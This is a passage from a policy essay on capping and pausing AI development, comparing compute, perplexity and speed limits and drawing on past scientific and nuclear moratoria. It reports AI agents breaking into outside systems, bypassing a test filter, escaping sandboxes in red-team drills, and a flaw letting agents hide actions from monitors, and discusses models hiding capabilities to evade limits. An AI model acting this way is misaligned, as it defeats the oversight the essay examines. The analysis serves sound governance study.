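A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. The same problem appears over a longer period. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's scores changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit close to GPT-4's level would have blocked GPT-4.5 but little else OpenAI released in that time. Such a limit would matter much more now, because OpenAI's pre-training has improved rapidly in 2026.

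Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure. Developers normally want a good score, but under a limit they would want a bad one, and it is easy to make a model predict badly. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z. A less extreme version would also work. Suppose one token makes up 1 in 200 of the tokens in the test, and the developer trains the model to give it a probability of 10⁻²⁰. That adds about 0.23 to the model's log-perplexity, enough to make a model at 0.76 score like GPT-3.5.

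Auditors would notice this if they examined the errors, and Larsen and colleagues expect them to catch other blatant tricks. Changes with a plausible technical purpose would be harder to judge. For example, a company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, which might worsen its ordinary perplexity. Auditors would have to inspect the training data and methods, and might have to retrain the model briefly to see whether it had hidden abilities.

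Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that he thinks this could make models more likely to behave in ways their developers did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of sets of practice problems for reinforcement learning, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of its recent incidents. A perplexity limit could therefore shift effort into a more dangerous part of AI development, much as SALT I's freeze on launchers encouraged both superpowers to add destabilising warheads.

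This shift would undermine the limit to the extent that reinforcement learning can substitute for better pre-training. Ivanov compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. At those rates, a perplexity limit would cut the speed of progress by about half, and a gain of 10 points would take 17 months instead of nine. The uncertainty range runs from 35% to 75% of the original speed, and Ivanov says the result may not apply to closed models. The data also come from a period without a limit. Companies that could no longer improve pre-training would put more money into other ways of improving their models, so progress might slow by less than half.

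Larsen and colleagues think current pre-trained models may already be good enough for companies to build a superhuman AI researcher through post-training alone. They also warn about an overhang, a stock of improvements that companies have discovered but are not allowed to use. If pre-training methods improved threefold a year during a two-year limit, a company that then broke the limit could immediately get nine times as much from its chips. They would still support the limit, because it would gain time and set a standard that others could improve. They would prefer to also restrict research on pre-training methods, as the MIRI treaty would.

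### Limits on speed

Another option is to limit how quickly capabilities grow instead of setting a maximum. The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in the US Congress, would let the government require such limits and would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Epoch AI has estimated that the best models gain 16.6 points a year on its index. At that rate, they would gain about 25 points in 18 months, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4o and o3 on Anthropic's version of the index.

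If the government allowed 8 points a year, about half that pace, companies would take about two years to make the progress they would otherwise make in one. Researchers and governments would have more time to respond, but the limit would not set a level at which development must stop. It would be more useful if AI began to speed up its own development, because progress without the limit would then be much faster.

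Measurement errors are a bigger problem for a speed limit than for a fixed maximum, because inspectors have to compare two uncertain scores. If each score had a margin of error of 3 points, the difference between them would have a margin of about 4. In three months, a company that kept to the limit would gain 2 points and one that ignored it would gain about 4, so inspectors could not tell them apart. After a year the gap would be more than 8 points, enough to detect, but the offending company would already have had months to use its better model. A company could also cheat by inflating its first score, so that its later growth looked smaller.

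Dario Amodei proposes a simpler limit, a waiting period. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also wants a legal speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

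A fixed wait before a company can use each new model slows development proportionally more as development gets faster. If a company produced a new model every 12 weeks and could not start work on the next one during a two-week wait, each cycle would take 14 weeks. If AI had shortened the cycle to two weeks, the same wait would double it. In practice, researchers could keep working with older models, so the delay would be smaller. Inspectors would need access to the company's internal records to check that nobody had used the new model early.

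### Combining the measures

None of these quantities meets every requirement for a workable limit. The table also includes capability scores, because a limit on growth depends on them.

| Quantity | Relation to danger | Who could check it | Main ways around it | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loose, and looser as methods improve | Inspectors with chip records | Better methods, longer reasoning, hidden chips | Has to fall regularly |
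| Perplexity | Reflects pre-training only | Auditors with the pre-trained model and a shared set of texts | Reinforcement learning, deliberately bad prediction | Has to tighten as post-training improves |
| Capability score | Close for the skills it tests | Evaluators with access to unreleased models | Deliberately poor performance on tests | Needs new tests as models master old ones |
| Growth rate | Affects the time to respond, not the level of danger | Evaluators who test repeatedly | Inflated starting score, secret use of better models | Government can change the permitted rate |

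Kaplan would track loss along with capability once all training is done, the ability to evade monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants independent auditors to work inside companies, where they could test models that outsiders never see.

Combining measures makes cheating harder because one can reveal errors in another. Kaplan notes that loss tends to indicate a model's minimum capability, but not its maximum. If a model has very low loss but poor test scores, auditors should therefore suspect that its developer, or the model itself, is hiding capabilities. They should also question a company that used 10²⁶ FLOP for pre-training but reported a perplexity like GPT-3.5's. If a company switched to reinforcement learning, its capability score would rise even if its loss stayed the same.

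Governments could use chip counts to find large projects and compute thresholds to decide which ones need auditors. The auditors could check perplexity during pre-training and test capabilities before the company used the model internally. Crossing any one threshold might lead to closer inspection rather than an immediate halt, because using more measures produces more false alarms. If each of four measures wrongly flagged 5% of harmless models, and their errors were independent, at least one measure would flag about 19% of harmless models.

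Companies have commercial reasons to prefer one kind of limit to another. A fixed maximum lets followers catch up with the leader, while a limit on each company's growth keeps the companies in the same order, much as the naval ratios did for navies. A compute cap favours whichever company gets the most from each chip, and a perplexity cap favours the one that is best at reinforcement learning. OpenAI says that pausing some of its work in September put it at a real disadvantage to its competitors, so it would benefit from rules that made them pause too.

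The proposals may still be right despite these interests, and both companies gave competitors useful information by publishing their scores. But support for a limit is more persuasive when it comes from a company that expects the limit to hurt it. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its rivals, and so expects the recommended 10²⁵ threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. That makes the recommendation more credible, although extra duties would burden Anthropic far less than a cap would.

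## Past moratoria and how they ended

A moratorium is usually meant to end, unlike a cap, which can stay in force for as long as governments want it. Its exit criteria set out what has to happen first and who decides whether it has. Scientists and governments have declared enough moratoria since the 1950s to compare who declared them, what stopped, what conditions were supposed to end them, who judged whether those conditions were met, and what happened next.

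### Scientists who paused their own work

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and they called the result recombinant DNA. Their main worry, according to *Trust in Science*, was that nobody knew how the new combinations would behave. Researchers usually grew them in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might spread antibiotic resistance or carry genes from a tumour virus.

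In their July 1974 letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The pause was to last until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and reached "some resolution of the outstanding questions". That condition was vague, but the letter also called for an international meeting early the next year and asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to start work on guidelines.

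Many scientists protested the recombinant DNA pause, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories to check, though few laboratories could do the experiments and most of the people involved knew each other.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they agreed that researchers should plan containment as part of every experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk. Most of the work could then resume, but a few of the most dangerous experiments stayed off limits. In June 1976 NIH issued guidelines with four levels of physical containment. Researchers found little sign of the harms they had feared, so NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978 and had exempted most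 experiments by the early 1980s. NIH did not propose fully replacing the guidelines until August 2026, in its *Request for Comment*.

Flu researchers followed this example in 2012. The bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. That January, 39 researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on work that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and for governments to consider the risks. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that Fouchier admitted they also worried that a government might stop the research.

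The researchers extended their pause on modified H5N1 research and ended it after a year. CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) quotes their statement that they had met its aims "in some countries" and were close to doing so in others. The United States was still writing its rules. Kawaoka depended on American grants and had to wait, but Fouchier had other funding and planned to restart within weeks. He told NPR that the American decision might take one, two or three more years, and asked, "So, how long do you want us to wait?" (WFDD, 2013). The American rules came out four weeks later.

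Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist, called the restart "premature and irresponsible" because no independent party had compared the risks with the benefits. The researchers had set their own aims and decided that they had met them.

### The American funding pause

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and the controversial kind makes viruses deadlier or more contagious. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at its own laboratories, the American government stopped new funding for such work on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. It promised to end the pause once it had adopted a new policy, which it aimed to do in less than a year (U.S. Government, 2014). Agency heads could exempt research that was urgently needed for public health or national security.

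The US pause on funding high-risk virus research lasted 38 months. During it, officials commissioned a 1,000-page study of risks and benefits, held two conferences and took advice from an expert board. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a review by officials outside the agency that would pay for the research. Researchers could create a dangerous pathogen only if it was a credible source of a future pandemic. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that the government had paused 21 projects and later exempted 10 of them. NIH's director, Francis Collins, did not consider the new policy "a particularly significant change".

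Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, said in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* that he would have liked to see the reviews working before the pause ended. He had good reason, since the department reviewed only four projects in seven years, according to Epstein (2025) in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. It approved two with changes, funded the safer part of a third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create the kind of pathogens the reviews covered. Either many of those 63 misunderstood the definition or the reviews missed most of this research.

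In May 2025, a day before a broader policy was due to take effect, Donald Trump ordered another suspension and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement. They missed the deadline (Reason, 2025) and published the new policy in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) ends federal funding for research that could cause serious harm by, for example, making a pathogen more transmissible or recreating an extinct one. An independent body will review borderline projects. The 2025 suspension continues until that body exists and agencies have issued their guidance.

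Huxiu, a Chinese news site, reported in September that 40 projects would stay suspended. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The policy doesn't ban privately funded research, because that would require a new law.

### Nuclear tests without an agreed ending

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, which put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive. The United States and Britain stopped at the end of October. TIME reported that they promised to hold off for a year if the Soviet Union did too. The Soviet Union, which had resumed testing that autumn, stopped again after two tests in early November.

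The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a treaty in Geneva but never agreed on how the moratorium on nuclear testing should end. The United States and Britain extended their promises not to test to the end of 1959, and the Soviet Union said it would not test until someone else did. President Eisenhower then said that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

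On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a series of about 50 tests, including the largest man-made explosion ever. The United States resumed testing underground two weeks later but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until the following April. TIME reported that American scientists had by then concluded that the Soviet Union was catching up in many areas. Glenn Seaborg, who ran the American nuclear programme, opposed any return to an "uncontrolled moratorium", according to the State Department's *October 1961*.

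The moratorium still brought almost three years with very little new fallout. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* credits public concern about fallout from the new tests with forcing governments back to negotiations. The resulting 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance, but allowed underground tests.

### Embryos and whales

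Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so any resulting child can pass the change on. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* describes two conditions that the organisers of an international summit set in 2015 for using the technique to create children: scientists had to resolve the safety problems, and there had to be a consensus in favour. Researchers can test safety, but the organisers did not say whose consensus they meant or how anyone would recognise it.

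In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited to resist HIV. Scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. In May 2025 three organisations in cell and gene therapy called for a worldwide ten-year moratorium on editing the human germline. One of them, ISCT (2025), cites unproven safety, few medical uses and the lack of an ethical consensus. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out that the call has no legal force. Many countries, however, already forbid the practice.

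In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) argue for a moratorium lasting at least ten years and until strong ethical and legal rules are in place.

The moratorium on commercial whaling also began with a plan to reconsider. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. It promised to assess whale numbers by 1990 and consider other limits. Its scientists devised a cautious way to calculate sustainable catches, and the commission accepted the method in 1994. But members never agreed on how to inspect whaling ships, and many had come to oppose whaling on principle, so the limits are still zero in 2026.

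In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted to halt commercial whaling by setting catch limits to zero. Changing these limits takes three-quarters of the votes, so just over a quarter can keep the moratorium in place. Norway's formal objection to the decision exempted it, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan killed whales under an exception for scientific research until 2019, when it left the commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

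### What the exit criteria did

| Moratorium | Who declared it | What stopped | Condition for ending | Who judged | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Leading biologists | Two types of experiment | Some resolution of questions about hazards | Mostly biologists, at Asilomar | Restart with containment; guidelines in 1976, later relaxed |
| H5N1 transmission, 2012–13 | 39 flu researchers | Work making the virus spread more easily in mammals | 60 days for discussion, later extended | The same researchers | Restart; American funding rules four weeks later |
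| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | US government | New federal money for some work on three kinds of virus | Adoption of a new policy | US government | Restart with reviews; new suspension in 2025 and funding ban in 2026 |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Three governments, separately | All nuclear tests | None agreed | Each government for itself | Sudden Soviet restart; partial ban in 1963 |
| Heritable genome editing, 2015 onwards | Summit organisers; later, professional bodies | Creating children from edited embryos | Safety and consensus; ten years in the 2025 call | Nobody named | Births in 2018; still in place |
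| Commercial whaling, 1986 onwards | International Whaling Commission | Commercial catches by members that had not objected | Review by 1990, then a three-quarters vote | Member governments | Still in place; some countries left or opted out |

The two pauses that scientists themselves declared were short and led to rules within two years. Both involved a small community that could do other research in the meantime. The 1974 letter's wording was hardly more precise than the 2015 summit's, but its authors had planned a meeting for a specific task, and NIH was ready to turn the results into rules. Nobody had a comparable task for genome editing. The recombinant DNA researchers were also lucky that the danger turned out to be smaller than they had feared. If early experiments had gone badly, the same meeting might have led to a much longer pause.

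A condition for ending a moratorium can be easy to check and still achieve little. The 2014 pause on gain-of-function funding required the American government to adopt a policy but did not require evidence that the policy worked, so funding resumed with Collins seeing little change. A condition like "consensus" is hard to check, so opponents can always say that it hasn't been met. People who want a permanent ban may welcome this, but governments that accept a temporary pause and end up with an indefinite one, as the whaling countries did, have reason to refuse the next one.

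The H5N1 pause, the 2014 funding pause and the preparation of the 2026 policy each took three to six times as long as planned. Research stayed on hold during these delays, so slow decisions prolonged restraint. After 1959, by contrast, any country could resume nuclear tests at will.

The people who judged whether to end the 1974 and 2012 moratoria wanted to get back to work. They also knew the most about the experiments, which is the usual argument for letting them decide. When Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT in July 1976, it instead appointed a panel of residents from outside the field. The panel questioned scientists on both sides and recommended that the work go ahead with extra safeguards, and the city agreed in February 1977. The process took about seven months, roughly as long as the scientists' own pause in 1974. One case proves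 little, but it is a reason to doubt that outsiders must be slow or hostile to research.

### What Asilomar left out

The Asilomar meeting dealt with laboratory accidents. *A Controversy On Tape* describes wider questions that people were already asking, such as whether moving genes between species was ethical and whether it would lead to the genetic engineering of humans. The organisers left these out, along with deliberate misuse. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the treaty banning biological weapons came into force only a month after the meeting. Soviet weapons scientists were by then starting to use the new genetic techniques in secret, and containment rules for honest laboratories could not stop them.

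Critics also object that scientists decided which questions mattered. *A Reset for Bioethics* (2025), from the organisers of a genome-editing summit, calls for an end to this "science-and-technology first" approach.

Defenders reply that the meeting succeeded because it was narrow. In four days, biologists could agree on what precautions each experiment needed, but they could not have settled whether people should ever alter human embryos. The genome editing debate supports this, since the 2015 conditions are still unmet after 11 years. But the questions left out remained unresolved, and the dispute in Cambridge broke out the year after Asilomar, partly because residents had had no say. A narrow meeting is a good way to restart research safely when the main danger is an accident, but it is much less useful against people who intend harm.

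### When the paused work makes money

Most of the researchers in these cases gave up time and publications, not sales. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* records that two of the projects affected by the 2014 pause kept their grants and redirected the money to other work. AI companies that stopped training new models would have no such grants and would still have to pay for their chips.

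The American government also relied mainly on control over its own funding. Fouchier could plan to restart before Kawaoka because he had another source of funds, and a funding pause would not affect a company that supports itself through sales.

Scientists paused recombinant DNA research in 1974, shortly before it became a business. In November, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique. The inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had both signed the July letter calling for the pause. Applying for a patent did not break the pause, and the patent eventually earned about $255 million. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, two months before NIH issued its guidelines. The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money, and bills in Congress to cover everyone else failed. Paul Berg, who led the appeal for the pause, later argued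 that scientists must agree on rules early, because it is too late once companies dominate a field.

Embryo editing may be reaching that stage. In November 2025 the three organisations repeated their call because of news about companies trying to normalise the practice, according to ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025).

Berg's conclusion is too strong if a regulator has real power. In March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded Boeing's best-selling aircraft, the 737 MAX. Boeing had to correct the flight-control software and airlines had to retrain pilots. The FAA, not Boeing, decided when they had done enough. Boeing repeatedly predicted an early return, and in December 2019 the head of the FAA told the company that its schedule was unrealistic. The grounding lasted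 20 months and cost Boeing about $20 billion. The FAA could hold out because American airlines can't legally fly passengers in an aircraft it has grounded, and after the crashes few people were asking it to hurry.

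## Conditional pauses in AI development

No American regulator can suspend the use of an AI model the way the FAA grounded the 737 MAX. People who want a pause have had to appeal to developers and lawmakers, and to propose their own conditions for ending it.

### Appeals for a pause

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and independent experts would check that everyone followed them. The letter didn't say what should happen if the rules weren't ready after six months, or how to tell in advance whether a new model would be more powerful than GPT-4. More than 20,000 people signed it, but no leading developer stopped in response. Elon Musk, who signed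 it, announced a new AI company less than four months later.

The institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for a ban on developing it, with no fixed period, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and strong public support. Pollsters could measure public support if everyone agreed on a question and a threshold. Scientific consensus is harder to establish, because nobody has said which scientists count or how many of them could dissent. The 2015 genome-editing summit set a similar condition, which is still unmet. Developers could also accept the statement and keep building better models, since nobody knows which training run would produce superintelligence.

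### Promises to stop

Some companies wrote stopping rules for themselves. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that a careful developer who stopped alone would leave the field to less careful ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that safe AI was possible. Unlike the earlier promise, which tied the decision to published levels of capability, this condition depends on what the company believes at the time.

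In August 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still contained a firmer rule, a promise to halt development of any model with "critical" capabilities. But a 2025 revision allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. The new version could well be better, but OpenAI was changing the rule in the same month it first had to apply it.

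### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's first pause came after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. It immediately stopped research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided one by one which could safely resume. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, which had not taken part in the attack.

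OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed that the company had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many Astra jobs were waiting for more secure computing environments. Smaller training runs continued, as did Astra work that already met the new security rules. OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment before starting the largest run, but it set no measurable standard for that evidence.

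The second pause began in September, after an agent bypassed a filter in its test environment and reached a public chatbot on the internet. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. On 25 September the company announced that it had stopped training and testing its newest models and using them internally with tools. ChatGPT and the service that gives other businesses access to OpenAI's models kept running. Condon quotes OpenAI's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

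During the pause, OpenAI told teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. The company also barred internet access during frontier training. It resumed training on 1 October, six days after announcing the pause, but made this public only on 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It planned a new run with more alignment training instead of restarting the one in which the agent had escaped.

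Both times, OpenAI chose the conditions for resuming and decided it had met them, as the flu researchers did in 2013. The pauses are good evidence that a company with billions of dollars in sales can stop some of its most important research at short notice, but much weaker evidence about a long halt, because OpenAI kept selling its existing models and lost only days or weeks of progress.

OpenAI has a more precise rule for individual alarms. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to stop the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. A similar rule for whole training runs would make false alarms much more expensive, but setting the trigger, the deadline and the default in advance would leave a company less room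 to reinterpret its promise later.

### What rivals were doing

Pausing put OpenAI at a disadvantage. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI complained in November that it could not know whether its rivals were following similar standards, and proposed shared limits as the remedy.

At least one rival had also paused over the summer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in late July. In mid-August, Anthropic argued that the safeguards described in a 186-page report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, giving no sign that it had paused. It disclosed the pause only around the start of September. OpenAI was hardly more open in the autumn, and a competitor trying to match its September pause might have waited three weeks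 longer than OpenAI did.

Companies could solve part of this problem by announcing when each pause starts and ends. Each could do so alone, without an agreement that might break antitrust law. But rivals would still have to believe the announcements. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now runs an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

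Anthropic's later steps are more predictable. It moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, and Landymore reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. It also always waits 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that the wait could grow. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. In the earlier example of a 12-week cycle, that would increase the total from 14 weeks to between 21 and 25.

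Investors did not seem to mind the delay and waiting period that Amodei announced. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the announcement, although other news may have contributed.

A fixed wait is easy for inspectors to check, but it ends on schedule even if researchers have just found something alarming. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that pacing should mean taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that is. This is a better safety rule, but it requires standards that a model can pass or fail.

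### Permission to continue

Carlsmith thinks people who design pauses give too little attention to what a pause must allow. A system for restraining AI has to stop dangerous projects, but it also has to let safety research continue and approve the next stage of development once that stage is safe enough.

Carlsmith has a practical reason for caring about approval. Governments change, new developers appear, and research on algorithms is hard to police, so a ban meant to last decades would probably break down. If it did, people would be safer only to the extent that researchers had used the time well. Much safety research requires access to advanced models, including models that can do alignment research themselves. He also expects governments to be more willing to adopt a pause if they can see how it might end.

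He therefore prefers standing rules to a single pause followed by an unrestricted race. A neutral third party would certify that a company had met the standards for each stage, as regulators do for aircraft and nuclear reactors. The standards might have to loosen if unapproved projects were catching up, because holding back the careful developers would then achieve less.

Someone who thinks current methods can never produce safe superintelligence will see little use in an approval process. On that view, alignment research on powerful models mostly risks speeding up their development, and governments should stop everything first and work out the conditions later. Carlsmith accepts that a simple ban might be all that governments can manage at first. The two sides disagree largely about whether safety research is likely to succeed, which affects how long a pause should last and how it should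 end.

### How much delay is worth having?

Carlsmith's test for another year of delay compares the safety gained with the other dangers people face in the meantime. Suppose superintelligence would cause a catastrophe with probability *p* if someone built it now, or *q* if they built it a year later. Suppose also that waiting brings a probability *b* of dying, or of a different catastrophe, that safe superintelligence would have prevented. The chance of reaching a good outcome is 1 − *p* without the delay and (1 − *b*)(1 − *q*) with it. Waiting is therefore better when

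*p* − *q* > *b*(1 − *q*)

Carlsmith puts *b* at 0.75% a year for people now alive and 0.1% a year for civilisation, and the latter comes to roughly 10% over a century. If *q* is 20%, a year's research has to cut the risk by more than 0.6 percentage points to justify the wait for people now alive, or 0.08 points for civilisation. Carlsmith thinks researchers could easily achieve reductions of that size for at least a few years.

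The table shows how many whole years of delay would be worthwhile if the risk starts at 20% and research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | For people now alive | For civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 years | 12 years |
| 10% | 10 years | 29 years |
| 2% | None | About 70 years |

Slower research can justify a longer delay, because the gains worth waiting for take longer to achieve. But if research is too slow, people now alive lose more by waiting than they gain. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured how fast alignment research reduces the risk of catastrophe.

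Bostrom's 2026 analysis counts only people now alive, and also considers how good their lives would be. As Carlsmith summarises it, Bostrom would accept a slowdown of a few years, starting once developers have built the most advanced systems they can make safe. In this analysis, a delay of a decade or more would do existing people more harm than good unless the risk of death from superintelligence fell quickly enough, even if that risk started at 99%.

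Carlsmith considers it a glaring moral omission to leave out future generations when their existence is at stake. Bostrom's calculation can still be correct for the people it covers, and it explains why someone who is old or ill might reasonably oppose a long pause. But people alive today may also care what happens to their grandchildren and to humanity after they die, so a calculation based on their own lifespans may not reflect even their own wishes.

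The background risks could also change during a pause. If existing AI tools helped halve deaths, the threshold for people now alive would halve too. If those tools made engineered pandemics easier and raised the other risks to civilisation from 0.1% to 0.5% a year, the threshold for civilisation would be five times as high. Safe superintelligence might also not remove these risks immediately, in which case waiting would do less harm.

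The calculation counts against requiring near certainty about safety before a pause can end. In the fastest case in the table, waiting stops being worthwhile for people now alive after six years, when the remaining risk is about 2.4%. For civilisation, it remains worthwhile until the risk is about 0.3%. Many scientists might still disagree about safety at either point, so requiring consensus could prolong a pause after it is no longer worthwhile. This assumes that someone can measure the remaining risk.

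### Would progress catch up?

Delay would be less valuable if it led to the overhang that Larsen and colleagues fear, in which unused methods and faster chips accumulate during the pause. Progress might then advance rapidly once the pause ended, leaving safety researchers little time to study each new model.

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for other technologies that had improved steadily, stopped for some outside reason such as a war or a ban, and then improved unusually fast because their inputs had become better in the meantime. Heninger searched several hundred graphs from a database of 135 performance curves, which mostly track cost and production, and from 21 case studies of technological progress.

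Only the land speed record came close to catching up with its earlier trend after a pause. It stood still from 1939 to 1947 and made no significant progress until 1963, when drivers began using jet engines developed for aircraft. The record then rose very quickly for two years, but it fell just short of its earlier trend and soon stalled again. Progress in optical cables looks more like catching up, but it had paused because the next design needed three improvements at once, not because anyone had held it back.

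Heninger concluded that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower speed after a ban, if the ban ended at all. Governments often extend temporary restrictions or replace them with permanent ones. Investors and skilled workers leave fields they expect governments to restrict. AI developers also buy a large share of advanced chips, so a long ban on training would reduce the money available for improving chips.

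The graphs are a useful check on the assumption that progress must catch up after a pause, but not a strong test. Few of them include a pause imposed from outside, so even a real tendency to catch up might appear only once or twice. Heninger's explanations also fit a ban lasting years much better than a company's delay of a few weeks, because such a short delay gives investors and researchers little reason to leave.

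A developer that delays briefly will probably make up some of the lost time. If Anthropic's computing capacity doubles every nine months, in line with the world's, it will have about 11% more after a six-week delay. A training run that would have taken three months could then finish about nine days sooner, recovering nine of the 42 days lost. The company could recover more if its researchers also improved their methods during the delay. A longer pause by every developer would give such improvements more time to accumulate, but it would also give investors more reason to stop paying for them.

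### Evidence for restarting

Even a well-designed approval process needs evidence that a model is safe. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

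A safety case based on a model's limited abilities may be enough to justify continuing to use that model, but it is a poor reason to build a stronger one, because the case gets weaker as the model's successors improve. To decide whether a pause can end, evaluators need evidence about the next model's behaviour, or about safeguards that would still work if it behaved badly.

METR and another group, Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's safeguards earlier in the year and found several flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI told the groups that it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it was using. Reuters reports that neither group had verified the fixes when they published their findings in October, three weeks after OpenAI resumed training.

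Counting incidents gives only a rough idea of the risk. According to 北京商报, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and disclosed three, or about one in 47,000, in which its models had reached real outside systems. A more capable model might do so at a different rate, and a model that recognised a test might behave better in it than in ordinary use. A single break-in can give a company good reason to stop, but thousands of uneventful runs are much weaker evidence that it is safe to restart.

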